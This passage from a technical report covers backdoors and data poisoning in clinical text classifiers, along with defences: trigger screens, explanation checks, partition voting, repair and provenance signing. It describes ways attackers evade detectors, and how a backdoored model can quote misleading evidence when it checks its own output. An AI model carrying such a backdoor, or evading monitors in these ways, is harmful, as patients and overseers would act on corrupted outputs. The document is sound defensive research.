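Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms, but it can miss more poisoned examples. In one of Tamang's runs, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned X-rays without a false alarm. When he also required a spectral score in the top 10% of the class, the combined rule caught only 145. The class had 1,449 images, so the combined rule could flag at most 145.

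### Correct labels and attackers who know the filter

Clean-label attacks are the hardest for a label audit to find because the poisoned documents are correctly labeled. Jin and colleagues state that their filter does not work against these attacks. Even if the audit flags a poisoned note for another reason, a reviewer will find that the label is correct and may return the note to the training set with the trigger still in it.

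A label audit flags documents with a low predicted probability for their recorded class. Kirci and Gursoy's strongest clean-label attack poisons such documents, so an audit might still catch them. But once the audit's own model has learned the trigger from other poisoned documents, it may give these documents a high probability for that class. Kirci and Gursoy did not test their attack against any defence, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

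Clean-label poison should also be harder to find by clustering, because each poisoned document has the normal content of its class. SCOUT has a better chance in principle, since it looks for influential words whether or not the labels are correct, but Afane and colleagues report no clean-label test.

An adaptive attacker can make any of these searches harder. The attacker can get around clustering with a 35% limit by adding more poison to a rare class. To get around SCOUT, the attacker could put two different nonsense words in each poisoned note. If either word alone activates the backdoor, removing one leaves the other, and the score may hardly change. Afane and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

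Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade GradSentry. They added ordinary sentences to the poisoned questions and put 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious link. GradSentry caught every poisoned example on all four datasets. However, the researchers designed both the attack and the defence, and every poisoned answer still contained the link. An attacker who falsifies a billing code does not need to add anything as conspicuous as a link.

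## Checking a trained classifier and limiting what poison can do

Filters that run before training miss some poisoned documents, and a hospital that buys a trained classifier may never see the training documents. It can still screen incoming documents for triggers, compare the classifier's output with that of other models, or try to remove a backdoor with further training. A hospital that trains its own classifier can also split the training data so that a few poisoned documents cannot change the result.

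### Removing words that do not fit

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes deleting suspicious words from a document before the classifier receives it. The method uses a language model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the text with and without each word. The suspicion score of word i is p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A nonsense word such as "mn" makes a sentence hard to predict, so removing it lowers perplexity sharply. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without losing accuracy on clean texts.

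In a test on film sentences with rare words as triggers, ONION cut the attack success rate against a BERT classifier from 100% to 38%. It found the trigger in about three quarters of the poisoned sentences, and the attack succeeded every time the trigger remained. It also deleted words from 29% of clean sentences. The results suggest that these mistaken deletions reduce accuracy, although Qi and colleagues conclude that the effect is small. The classifier correctly classified about 90% of the clean sentences that lost no words and about 82% of those that lost at least one, but the second group may have been harder to classify anyway.

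Most of the words that ONION deleted by mistake were rare, which is a problem for clinical notes. Qi and colleagues did not test any clinical notes, but "pt c/o SOB, hx CF" (patient complains of shortness of breath, history of cystic fibrosis) would probably be about as hard for GPT-2 to predict as a nonsense trigger. A hospital could replace GPT-2 with a model trained on clinical notes so that "CF" no longer stood out, but then the trigger "cf" would not stand out either.

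A second problem is that deleting a trigger changes perplexity less in a long document. Perplexity is e^(L/n), where n is the number of words and L is the sum of how hard each word is to predict. Suppose deleting a trigger lowers L by 10. Ignoring the small change in n, perplexity falls by about 39% in a 20-word sentence but by only 0.7% in a 1,400-word discharge summary. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed on long film reviews for this reason. Checking each sentence separately might help.

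ONION also depends on the trigger being out of place. In tests on three datasets, *BadLLM-TG* found that ONION lowered the average success rate of rare-word attacks on BERT from 93% to 12%. Attacks that used an added sentence as the trigger still succeeded 88% of the time, because each word in the sentence fits the words next to it. ONION had almost no effect on attacks with triggers based on syntax or Biblical style.

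### Predictions that survive heavy alteration

*STRIP* (2019) describes a way to screen images by testing how easily the model's prediction changes. It overlays the incoming image with many others, one at a time, and records the class that the model assigns to each mixture. The predicted class of an ordinary image usually changes as other images obscure it, but a backdoored model tends to keep outputting the target class as long as the trigger is present. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the idea to text and other data.

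The software measures how much the predictions vary by calculating their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of altered copies in each class. For example, it could make ten copies of a referral letter and replace half the words in each with words from other letters. If the model marks five copies as urgent and five as routine, the entropy is 1. If it marks all ten as routine, the entropy is 0 and the letter is suspect.

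Clean letters can also have an entropy of 0. A model trained on an archive in which 95% of notes are routine will probably mark most scrambled text as routine, whether or not it contains a trigger. A pathology report that repeats the word "breast" may keep its category through many alterations because the genuine evidence for that category is strong. Replacing half of the words may also destroy a style or syntax trigger, and the predictions for the altered copies would then vary as they do for a clean document.

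A related screen called RAP adds one specially prepared word to each document. This word lowers the model's confidence on clean documents but has little effect when a trigger is present, according to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). In the *BadLLM-TG* tests, RAP reduced the success rate of rare-word attacks only to 64%, and the other three types of trigger still worked at least 80% of the time.

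### Comparing an explanation with the document

Unlike a BERT-type classifier, a language model used as a classifier can give a reason for its choice. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use this to look for backdoors. With their method, Groundedness Drift, the defender prompts the model for a category and a one-sentence summary of its answer, then measures how far the summary departs from the document. The defender does not need the model's weights, its training data or knowledge of the trigger.

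The score is D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂). G₁ is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the document, excluding common words and stock explanatory phrases. G₂ is the highest similarity between the summary and any single clause of the document, with distinctive words counting for more. If four of the summary's five content words occur in the document and no clause has a similarity above 0.8, D is 0.2. If the summary has nothing in common with the document, D is 1.

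To set the thresholds, the defender runs the model on 256 clean documents and groups them by the category it assigns. Each category's threshold is the score that only 5% of its group exceed. When a new document scores above the threshold for its predicted category, the system rejects it or sends it to a person. Categories with fewer than four clean examples share a threshold based on all 256.

Liu and Zou tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They poisoned 10% of the training data with one of four triggers: a rare word, a pair of rare words, an odd sentence about a 3D movie, or a fluent sentence about buying something with friends. Before screening, at least 98.7% of triggered texts received the attacker's category. The table shows how many still received it and were not flagged after screening, as a range across the four triggers.

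| Texts | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Short film reviews | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| Questions sorted by type | 0% | 0% |
| Comments marked as toxic or not | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| News sorted by topic | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

Groundedness Drift never flagged more than 3.7% of clean texts, within the target of at most 5%. With the same target, ONION missed an average of 74% of the attacks on Qwen2.5, compared with 3.7% for Groundedness Drift.

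It is not clear which thresholds produced these figures. Liu and Zou say that their method uses the 256 clean documents, but in their notes on reproducing the comparison they describe choosing every method's thresholds afterwards on the clean test texts. Thresholds chosen that way would automatically keep false alarms below 5%, so the 3.7% figure needs confirming on new documents.

The 50.3% came from the fluent sentence in news articles. The same trigger got through 1% of the time with Mistral, so Liu and Zou attribute the failure to the way Qwen2.5 writes explanations. In one training run, generating five explanations per article and using the highest score reduced the Qwen2.5 figure to 5.3%, but took five times as many queries.

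None of the five datasets is clinical, and clinical notes would be harder. If a note contains "SOB" and the summary contains "shortness of breath", the two share no words, so the score rises even though the summary is accurate. The thresholds would rise too, which would let more attacks through. A long discharge summary also mentions many conditions, so a model could support a wrong code with words that appear in the text.

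The number of clean examples matters too. If 5% of notes are urgent, a sample of 256 contains about 13 urgent ones, and the threshold for that category depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. The same sample spread evenly over 50 codes has about five notes per code. A hospital with hundreds of codes would need far more clean notes or have to rely mainly on the shared threshold.

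### Attackers who also train the explanation

In these tests, the attacker poisoned only the categories. Liu and Zou then tried an adaptive attacker who also trains the model to write a plausible explanation based on the document. On news articles with Qwen2.5, the screen missed between 69% and 92% of these attacks, even when they allowed it to flag 10% of clean articles.

They therefore added a second check for articles that pass the first. They ask the model to quote the evidence for its answer, then have it classify the quotations alone, the article without them, and up to five parts of the article. The article is suspect if the model assigns a different category to the quotations alone or to most of the parts. This takes up to 12 queries.

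With both checks, 46–63% of attacks still got through at the 10% level. Allowing the checks to flag 20% of clean articles lowered this only to 43–51%. Liu and Zou consider these rates too high for automatic blocking, though the checks could help decide which documents a person should read.

One difficulty is that the compromised model checks its own output. It can quote a real passage that had no influence on its answer, or even the trigger sentence, as evidence. A separate model could check the evidence instead, but this would add cost.

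### Scanning the whole model

Lyu describes two detectors that examine a model instead of each document. AttenTD checks whether an added word draws the model's attention away from the rest of the text, as triggers often do in backdoored BERT-type models. TABDet tries a large set of candidate triggers and records the scores the model gives to the correct class. Backdoored models produce some unusually low scores, and a small neural network learns to recognise this pattern from examples of clean and backdoored models.

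A hospital could run such a scan once, before using a downloaded classifier. But a list of candidate words is unlikely to activate a style or syntax trigger. Lyu also reports that simple measurements of average attention did not reveal models trained with a loss that concentrates attention, the technique behind BadCLM.

### Disagreement between independent models

A backdoor planted in one model should not affect another trained on different data. A hospital could therefore run several models on every document and review the documents on which they disagree. Unlike a trigger screen, this comparison can also reveal the effects of label flipping, as long as the other models did not learn the same false labels.

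Abtahi proposes a version of this called MEDLEY. It combines models from different suppliers and with different designs, and sometimes includes older versions of the same model. The hospital first records how often the models normally disagree, then looks for sudden changes or for disagreements concentrated in one group of patients. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so staff cannot treat every disagreement as a sign of an attack.

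Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of a hospital's 2,000 monthly notes. That is 80 notes, give or take about nine by chance. Ten notes with a trigger would raise the total to about 90, which is hard to tell from normal variation. If all ten concern the same drug, and only 40 notes mention it, the hospital would find about 11 disagreements among those 40 notes, where it would normally expect one or two. But a hospital that checks hundreds of drugs every month will also find unusual clusters by chance.

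The models also need independent training data. Two models of different designs can learn the same false association if the hospital trains both on its own altered notes or if both suppliers used MIMIC. Abtahi suggests that when current models agree with each other but differ from older versions, the cause is probably a legitimate change in practice. That rule could fail if false corrections enter the training data, because every model retrained on them would change in the same direction.

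Abtahi calls MEDLEY a conceptual framework, labels every proposed configuration "unvalidated", and does not test whether MEDLEY detects a poisoned model. The paper also leaves open how many alerts MEDLEY would produce, how many would be false, how much computing it would need, and how staff would tell poisoning from normal change.

### Splitting the archive and voting

Partition voting tries to limit the damage without identifying the poisoned documents. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on each new document, which is assigned to the category with the most votes. Since each training document belongs to only one part, adding or removing a training document can change at most one vote.

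Suppose a hospital trains 51 models and they vote 38 to 13 to mark a letter as urgent. If an attacker switches 12 votes from "urgent" to "routine", the letter is still marked urgent, 26 to 25. A 13th switched vote reverses the result. If each altered document can affect only one model, no set of 12 altered documents could have changed this result, but 13 might have.

That condition depends on how the hospital assigns documents to models. If the assignment depends on the text, changing a document can move it from one part of the training data to another, affecting two models. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as a deletion plus an insertion, which would halve the guarantee to six documents. The hospital can keep the guarantee at 12 by assigning documents by something the attacker cannot change, such as a fixed record number. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order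 and random seed, so that a model always comes out the same if its part of the data is unaltered.

In general, if the winning category has a votes and the runner-up has b, the guarantee covers (a − b)/2 changed votes, rounded down. The system breaks ties by picking the category that comes first in a fixed list. If the runner-up comes before the winner in that list, the formula uses a − b − 1 instead of a − b, which doesn't change the result in this example.

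The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not be able to mislead models trained on clean data. Adding "breast" to a pathology report breaks this condition because it can mislead those models too.

Twelve documents is very few compared with the attacks described earlier. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned notes evenly over the 51 parts, every model is trained on about five of them and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when all 51 models agree, the result is guaranteed only if no more than 25 votes change. To guarantee a result against 250 poisoned notes, a hospital would need at least 501 models and a unanimous vote. Each model would then have about 20 notes to learn from in an archive of 10,000 and about 2,000 in an archive of a million, so a larger archive does help this defence.

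An attack can still fail when the guarantee no longer holds. If each model needs at least 50 poisoned notes to learn a trigger, the attacker would need at least 1,300 to plant the backdoor in 26 of the 51 models and change a unanimous vote. This estimate is an extrapolation from the experiments on poison counts and needs testing on document classifiers.

Levine and Feizi measured their guarantees on images. For handwritten digits, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against more than 500 added or deleted training images. For everyday photographs in ten classes, which are harder to recognise, the guarantee for at least half of the test images covered only nine added or deleted training images.

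They also developed a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each model then learns from all the texts or images but uses only the labels in its own part. At least half of the photographs had a guarantee against more than 300 flipped labels. This version would suit a hospital that is worried about its coders but trusts the text of its notes.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern. Further gains may be limited, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible.

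Splitting the archive hurts rare classes most. If a diagnosis code has 20 notes in the archive, random assignment leaves about 34 of the 51 models without any examples of it. At most 20 models can vote for that code, so it can win only if the other models divide their votes among several classes. The urgent class does better because its 500 notes give each model about ten, but that is still very little to learn from.

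Splitting the data also limits attacks on small groups of documents. An attacker who relabels 24 of the 40 urgent notes about one drug can affect at most 24 of the 51 models, too few to overturn a unanimous vote. A hospital could use partition voting for a few common categories, such as urgent and routine, and send documents that may need a rare code to a human coder. It would have to run all 51 models on every document, but training them may not take much longer than training one model on the whole archive.

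### Repairing a poisoned model

The most direct repair is to discard the model and train a new one from a trusted starting point on trusted documents. If the backdoor came from altered notes, this works as long as the hospital removes enough of them. If it came from a downloaded language model, training that model on clean notes may do little to remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on clean film sentences, and its rare-word triggers still worked 99.9% of the time. Backdoors fade at very different rates under clean training, as the earlier experiments showed.

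Two methods published in 2026 try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* proposes defensive poisoning, in which the defender adds four triggers of their own to the suspect training data. Each trigger appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with a meaningless string of words. Training on this mixture is meant to make the model process the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in similar ways. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the defensive triggers, and penalises it for producing the meaningless strings. If the triggers share enough of the model's internal representation, this fine-tuning also disables the attacker's trigger.

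*BadLLM-TG* instead tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and finds the 5% of documents on which the classifier's confidence varied most early in training. It takes the most common label among them as the target class. A large language model, Llama 3.3, then uses documents from that class to generate a possible trigger and adds it to documents from other classes. If the poisoned classifier does not switch to the target class, the language model revises the trigger. Finally, *BadLLM-TG* retrains the classifier on the original data plus copies that contain the reconstructed trigger but keep their recorded labels.

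The table shows average attack success rates before and after repair. The classifiers are BERT models trained on film sentences, hate speech and news. The chat models are Llama 2 and Qwen3, which the attacker trained to insult users or refuse requests. In both experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Trigger | Classifiers, before | Classifiers, trigger generation | Chat models, before | Chat models, 128 clean examples | Chat models, defensive poisoning |
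|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 15% | 65% | 54% | 1% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 5% | 88% | 82% | 1% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 95% | 19% | 90% | 87% | 1% |
| Writing style | 85% | 19% | 67% | 15% | 1% |

Defensive poisoning has the best results, but they come from models that generate text, not from classifiers. It also made the models less useful. The repaired Qwen3 correctly followed 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

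In a smaller Qwen3 model, four defensive triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but with six, attacks succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A hospital could not find the right number by testing, because it would not know the attacker's trigger. It would also need different triggers, since one of the four was "pt", a standard abbreviation for "patient".

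Trigger generation has the advantage of having been tested on classifiers. Repair lowered average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%, but one film-sentence classifier fell from 90.6% to 70.3% after repair of a syntax backdoor. On hate speech, three of the four repaired classifiers had the same clean accuracy, 89.54%, possibly because they put nearly every ordinary comment in the larger class.

The method may also struggle when few notes are poisoned. The lowest poison rate in the experiments was 10%. If 250 of 100,000 notes are poisoned, the 5% with the most variable confidence will include at least 4,750 clean notes out of 5,000. The most common label among those 5,000 could be the largest class or the one that coders most often get wrong, and the language model would then search for a trigger in the wrong place.

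A hospital cannot confirm that either repair has worked without the real trigger, but trigger generation at least produces a candidate. In one example, the language model correctly identified "cf" as the trigger from poisoned film sentences that contained it. A hospital could search for the candidate in its training archive and in the documents it has already classified, then have someone check the categories assigned to the documents that contain it.

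## Recording where data came from and who changed it

A hospital that suspects a trigger needs the exact documents and labels its model learned from, so that it can search them for the trigger or retrain without the notes that contain it. Some will have changed since training, because coders correct codes and doctors amend notes. Provenance records preserve the earlier versions and show who made each change.

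The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends logging the path that data take through an AI system, signing the original data and every revision, and keeping the history in a database that only accepts additions.

### Identity, time and a log of every change

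The hospital's software should make the first record when somebody writes a note or enters a code, storing the account, the time, the old value and the new one. If a program such as an AI scribe drafted the text, the software should also store the program's name and version. On a ward where staff share one login, the account identifies the ward but not the person.

These entries go into an audit log. If the log is append-only, nobody can edit or delete an entry, so each correction is added as a new entry. Suppose a coder enters J18.9 on Monday, changes it to another code on Tuesday and changes it back on Friday. The log has three entries, while an ordinary database may hold only J18.9. If the hospital copied its training set on Wednesday, investigators would need the log to find out why the model learned a different code.

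### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

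A hospital that computes a note's hash on arrival and again before training can tell whether the note changed in between. The comparison does not show who changed the note or which version is correct, and it fails if the attacker can also replace the stored hash.

Hashes can also protect the audit log. Each entry gets the hash hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁), which depends on the entry's content and the previous hash, so changing entry 500 changes every hash from that point on. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute them all, so someone outside the IT department should keep a copy of the latest hash.

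A digital signature can also show who signed a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It identifies a person only if nobody else has the private key and the checker knows whose public key it is.

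Before training, the hospital lists every note in the training set with its hash and label, and the responsible person signs the list. If anyone then adds, removes or alters a note, the training set will no longer match the list. The NSA guidance advises checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the database.

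None of this reveals a note or label that was already false when an authorised person entered it. If a coder records severe malnutrition for a moderate case, the hash protects the wrong code just as it would the right one. These records would not stop the insiders in Abtahi's scenarios, but they would show which account entered the data, so the hospital could find and remove the rest of that account's work.

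### Web images that changed after labelling

Hashes are good at detecting changes made to data between labelling and training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described an attack that makes such changes to image collections. Such collections often contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.

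"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed that each collection include a SHA-256 hash for every image, so that download software can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten collections studied adopted this. Two older collections already had hashes, but few people benefited because only one of the six most popular download programs for each checked them.

Strict hash checking also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its hash. A hospital would have the same problem if it converted old letters to a new file format. It can avoid this by keeping the original and storing the converted file as a new version with its own hash, as the NSA guidance recommends for lasting changes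 to data.

The defence also assumes that the list is trustworthy. An image that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash will pass every later check.

### From label versions to a signed model

Labels change more often than notes, so they need their own history. That history should number each version of a label and record the account that made the change, the time and preferably the reason. The signed list can then show that the hospital trained on note 4,812 with version 3 of its label, even if the label is now at version 5.

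Another record links each model to its training data. It contains the hash of the signed list, the hash of the language model that was fine-tuned, the version of the training program, the settings and the random seed. Staff can use it to find every model trained on a suspect note, or to repeat a model's training with one batch left out.

The last item to sign is the model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a signed list of hashes because a model usually consists of several files. It advises signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the model before publication, and checking the signature again just before use.

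CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a supplier can sign: that a model has a certain hash, that it came from certain data by a certain process, or that it has a property such as a test score. To trace an error to its source, a hospital that buys a classifier needs the claim about data and process. The signature proves only who made the claim, so a contractor who built a backdoored model like BadCLM could still give it a valid signature. If the hospital later discovered the backdoor, it could stop trusting the contractor's signature and look for other models the contractor had signed.

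### Controls on people with legitimate access

Because signatures do not reveal false labels, a hospital also needs controls on the people who enter and approve them.

For high-risk classes, two people should label each document independently. The second person should read every note that either the model or the first person labels "urgent", and review every change from "urgent" to another class. If the second person reads only notes labelled "urgent", an attacker can avoid the check by labelling urgent notes "routine". At the pace of the Salford clinicians, a second reading of 500 notes takes about 72 hours. If the two readers disagreed on 28% of notes, as in the radiology study, a third reader would need another 20 hours. Using two readers makes it hard to falsify labels from a single account, but a false statement in the note can still mislead them both.

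Separating duties makes it harder for one person to complete an attack. Someone who labels notes should not approve the training set, and someone who trains the model should not hold the key that signs the approved list. A small hospital may not have enough staff for this and might need an outside auditor to hold the key.

A limit on each source's share should apply within each class. A limit of 5% on the whole archive would still allow an attacker to relabel 150 of the 500 urgent notes in the earlier example. A limit of 10% of each class would stop the attacker after 50 notes, which would put the threshold for "urgent" at about 0.56 instead of 0.71. Such limits do less against backdoors with rare triggers, because several accounts could together add 100 poisoned notes without exceeding them. The NSA guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but the experiments on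 poison counts suggest this does little against a rare trigger.

The hospital should test every new model on a sealed test set labelled by people who do not label the training data, so that an attacker who falsifies training labels cannot also falsify the test. The set needs its own signed list and a log of who opens it. It also has to be large, since even with 200 urgent notes, a measured recall of 90% is accurate only to within about four percentage points. If 5% of notes are urgent, finding 200 of them in a random sample means labelling about 4,000 notes, which would take one reader roughly 570 hours.

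Finally, someone should approve each training set before the hospital retrains. That person can review a list of the labels that changed since the last version, since rereading 10,000 notes every month is impractical. The NSA guidance calls for renewed validation whenever a model incorporates user feedback, which would include reviewers' corrections.

A waiting period before approval also helps. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia articles just before a scheduled copy, so the false text entered training data before editors removed it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. Hospital labels get less scrutiny than Wikipedia articles, so reviewers would catch a smaller share of malicious changes during a short wait.

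### Tracing a fall in recall to one batch

Suppose a hospital has an archive of 10,000 notes, 500 of them labelled urgent, and retrains its classifier every month after reviewers correct some labels. Its sealed test set contains 200 urgent notes. The May model finds 178 of them and the June model only 146, so recall falls from 89% to 73%.

Staff first check the signatures of both model files and rerun both models on the sealed set, which requires the two signed models, their settings, and the sealed set with its signed list. If the June file does not match its signature, the drop may come from a change to the file after training rather than from the data. Staff also retrain the May model with several random seeds, using its signed training list. The result varies by about three notes, so a drop of 32 is unlikely to be chance.

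They then compare the May and June training lists. In this simplified example, the update added no notes, and the lists show that 212 labels changed. The label versions give the old and new category of each note, and the audit log gives the account that made the change.

| Account | Urgent to routine | Routine to urgent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 11 |
| C | 150 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 8 |

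Account C moved 30% of the urgent notes to "routine" and, according to the log times, made all its changes in one evening. Reading 150 summaries at the Salford pace would take more than 21 hours, so whoever used the account probably did not read them.

The hospital quarantines all 152 changes from account C until someone has checked them. It restores the May labels of those notes and keeps the other 60 corrections. The old labels are valuable because leaving the notes out would remove 30% of the model's urgent examples. Staff retrain the model with the June settings and seed from the record that links the model to its data. The new model finds 176 of the 200 urgent notes in the sealed set, close to the May result.

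Because the two training sets differ only in this batch, the result is strong evidence that the batch caused the fall. It does not show that the account's owner intended harm. Someone else may have stolen the password, or the owner may have misread an instruction or imported a faulty file. Two clinicians should read the 150 notes without seeing either label, since some of the changes may have been correct.

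The hospital must also find the patients whose notes the June model misclassified. If the model classified 2,000 notes that month, 200 of them urgent, it probably missed about 32 more urgent notes than the May model would have. Staff can run the repaired model on the same notes and read those that the two models classified differently. To do this, they need a record of which model version classified each note and what category it assigned. They should also check whether any of the wrong categories have entered the next training set.

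This recovery is easy because the attack was sudden and came from one account. The NSA guidance suggests that abrupt changes in performance are more likely to come from an attacker, and gradual ones from drift, a natural change in the data over time. That is a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can imitate drift by working slowly, and a new admission form can cause an abrupt change. Comparing each model with one from a year earlier, as well as with last month's, makes slow attacks easier to see.

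A backdoor might never set off this procedure, because recall on ordinary notes stays normal. But once someone finds a possible trigger by other means, staff can use the records to look up who added it and which models were trained on it.

### De-identified notes and keyed pseudonyms

Hospitals often de-identify notes before sharing them with researchers or contractors, removing names, patient numbers and other identifying details. This protects patients, but a contractor who finds a suspicious note may be unable to tell the hospital which record to check. De-identification also changes the text, so the shared copy and the original have different hashes. The hospital therefore needs a protected table that pairs the hash of each original with the hash of its shared copy.

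A keyed pseudonym links each note to its patient without revealing the patient number. The hospital computes P = HMAC(k, patient number), where k is a secret key and HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. The same patient always gets the same pseudonym, so the contractor can group a patient's notes. To trace a pseudonym back to a patient, the hospital recomputes its patients' pseudonyms and looks for the match.

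An ordinary hash without a key would not be safe. A ten-digit patient number has at most 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in seconds.

Staff accounts need pseudonyms too. If the hospital deletes the coders' names without replacing them, nobody outside the hospital can produce a table like the one above. De-identification may also shift dates by a different amount for each patient, which hides a burst of changes made on one evening, so the hospital should keep the true times in its own log.

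Someone outside the development team should hold the key. If that person loses it, the hospital can no longer trace the notes, and if it leaks, outsiders can test patient numbers against the pseudonyms. The hospital must still treat the notes as personal data, because it can restore the link and a rare disease or unusual history in the text may identify a patient even without the key.

### Signing and inventories in 2026

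Tools for signing models are now available, but publishers have adopted them unevenly. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the tool, reports work with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, but describes the result as a prototype.

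A signature helps only if the user checks it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's deployment software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users have to verify the signature themselves in a separate step.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that publishers rarely signed their models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. In 2023, they signed about 1,240 of roughly 2 million changes to these models, and only 296 of those signatures passed the site's check. On Maven Central, which hosts Java software and requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, though more than a quarter of those signatures could not be verified. The study found no evidence that well-known cyberattacks led more people to sign, which suggests that hospitals should require signatures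 in contracts instead of waiting for suppliers to offer them.

AI bills of materials, which list a model's data sets, licences, software and other parts in a machine-readable format, are less mature. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes the concept as still evolving across standards bodies and open-source projects. *AIBoMGen* (2026) says that adoption remains limited because few developers know about AI bills of materials, the tools are immature and updating the lists takes manual work.

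In the largest measurement of how much information is missing, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.70. Only 38,542 inventories, or 39%, named any data set. Because the researchers generated the inventories themselves, the study measures how much information publishers provide, not how many publish an inventory. Even when an inventory names a data set, a hospital would need the data set's hash to identify the exact version.

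These studies cover public model sites, so they do not show how many hospitals check signatures or keep inventories. A hospital can sign its own training lists and models, but for a model it buys, it depends on the supplier's records. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free of known compromised data. The certificate would not cover undiscovered poison, so the hospital should also ask for the signed list of training data, or at least for the supplier's commitment to keep that list and search it if someone later discovers a trigger.

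## What regulators require

Signed training lists and label histories help a hospital when something goes wrong, but whether it has to keep them depends on what the classifier is for. The same fine-tuned model may be a medical device on a ward, part of a validated computer system in a drug factory, or ordinary office software in a billing department.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Statutes and regulations bind everyone in their scope. Guidance describes how a regulator expects organisations to comply, but they may comply in another way if they can justify it. A voluntary framework is binding only if a contract or law requires compliance with it.

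### One model, three uses

A hospital that uses the model to suggest billing codes faces the fewest AI rules, even though billing is the use with the best-documented motive for false codes. US law excludes software for administrative work such as billing from its definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. In the EU, the model is probably not a medical device or intended for a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk, so the Act's duties on training data would not apply. Privacy and security rules for health data still apply, and an insurer can demand its money back if the codes are wrong.

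The rules are stricter if the hospital uses the model to mark reports as urgent. Under EU law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and most such software needs an outside assessment before sale. The AI Act treats software that needs this assessment as high-risk. Annex III of the Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A model that sorts referral letters for an outpatient clinic is not obviously emergency triage, so whether it is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a medical device.

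A supplier cannot avoid the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component simply by calling a triage component an efficiency feature. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency from the definition, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health. Borderline cases remain unsettled because the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft that month, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

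In the US, software that supports a clinician's decision can fall outside medical device rules if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A classifier that outputs only "routine" gives the clinician no basis to review, so it probably does not qualify for this exclusion.

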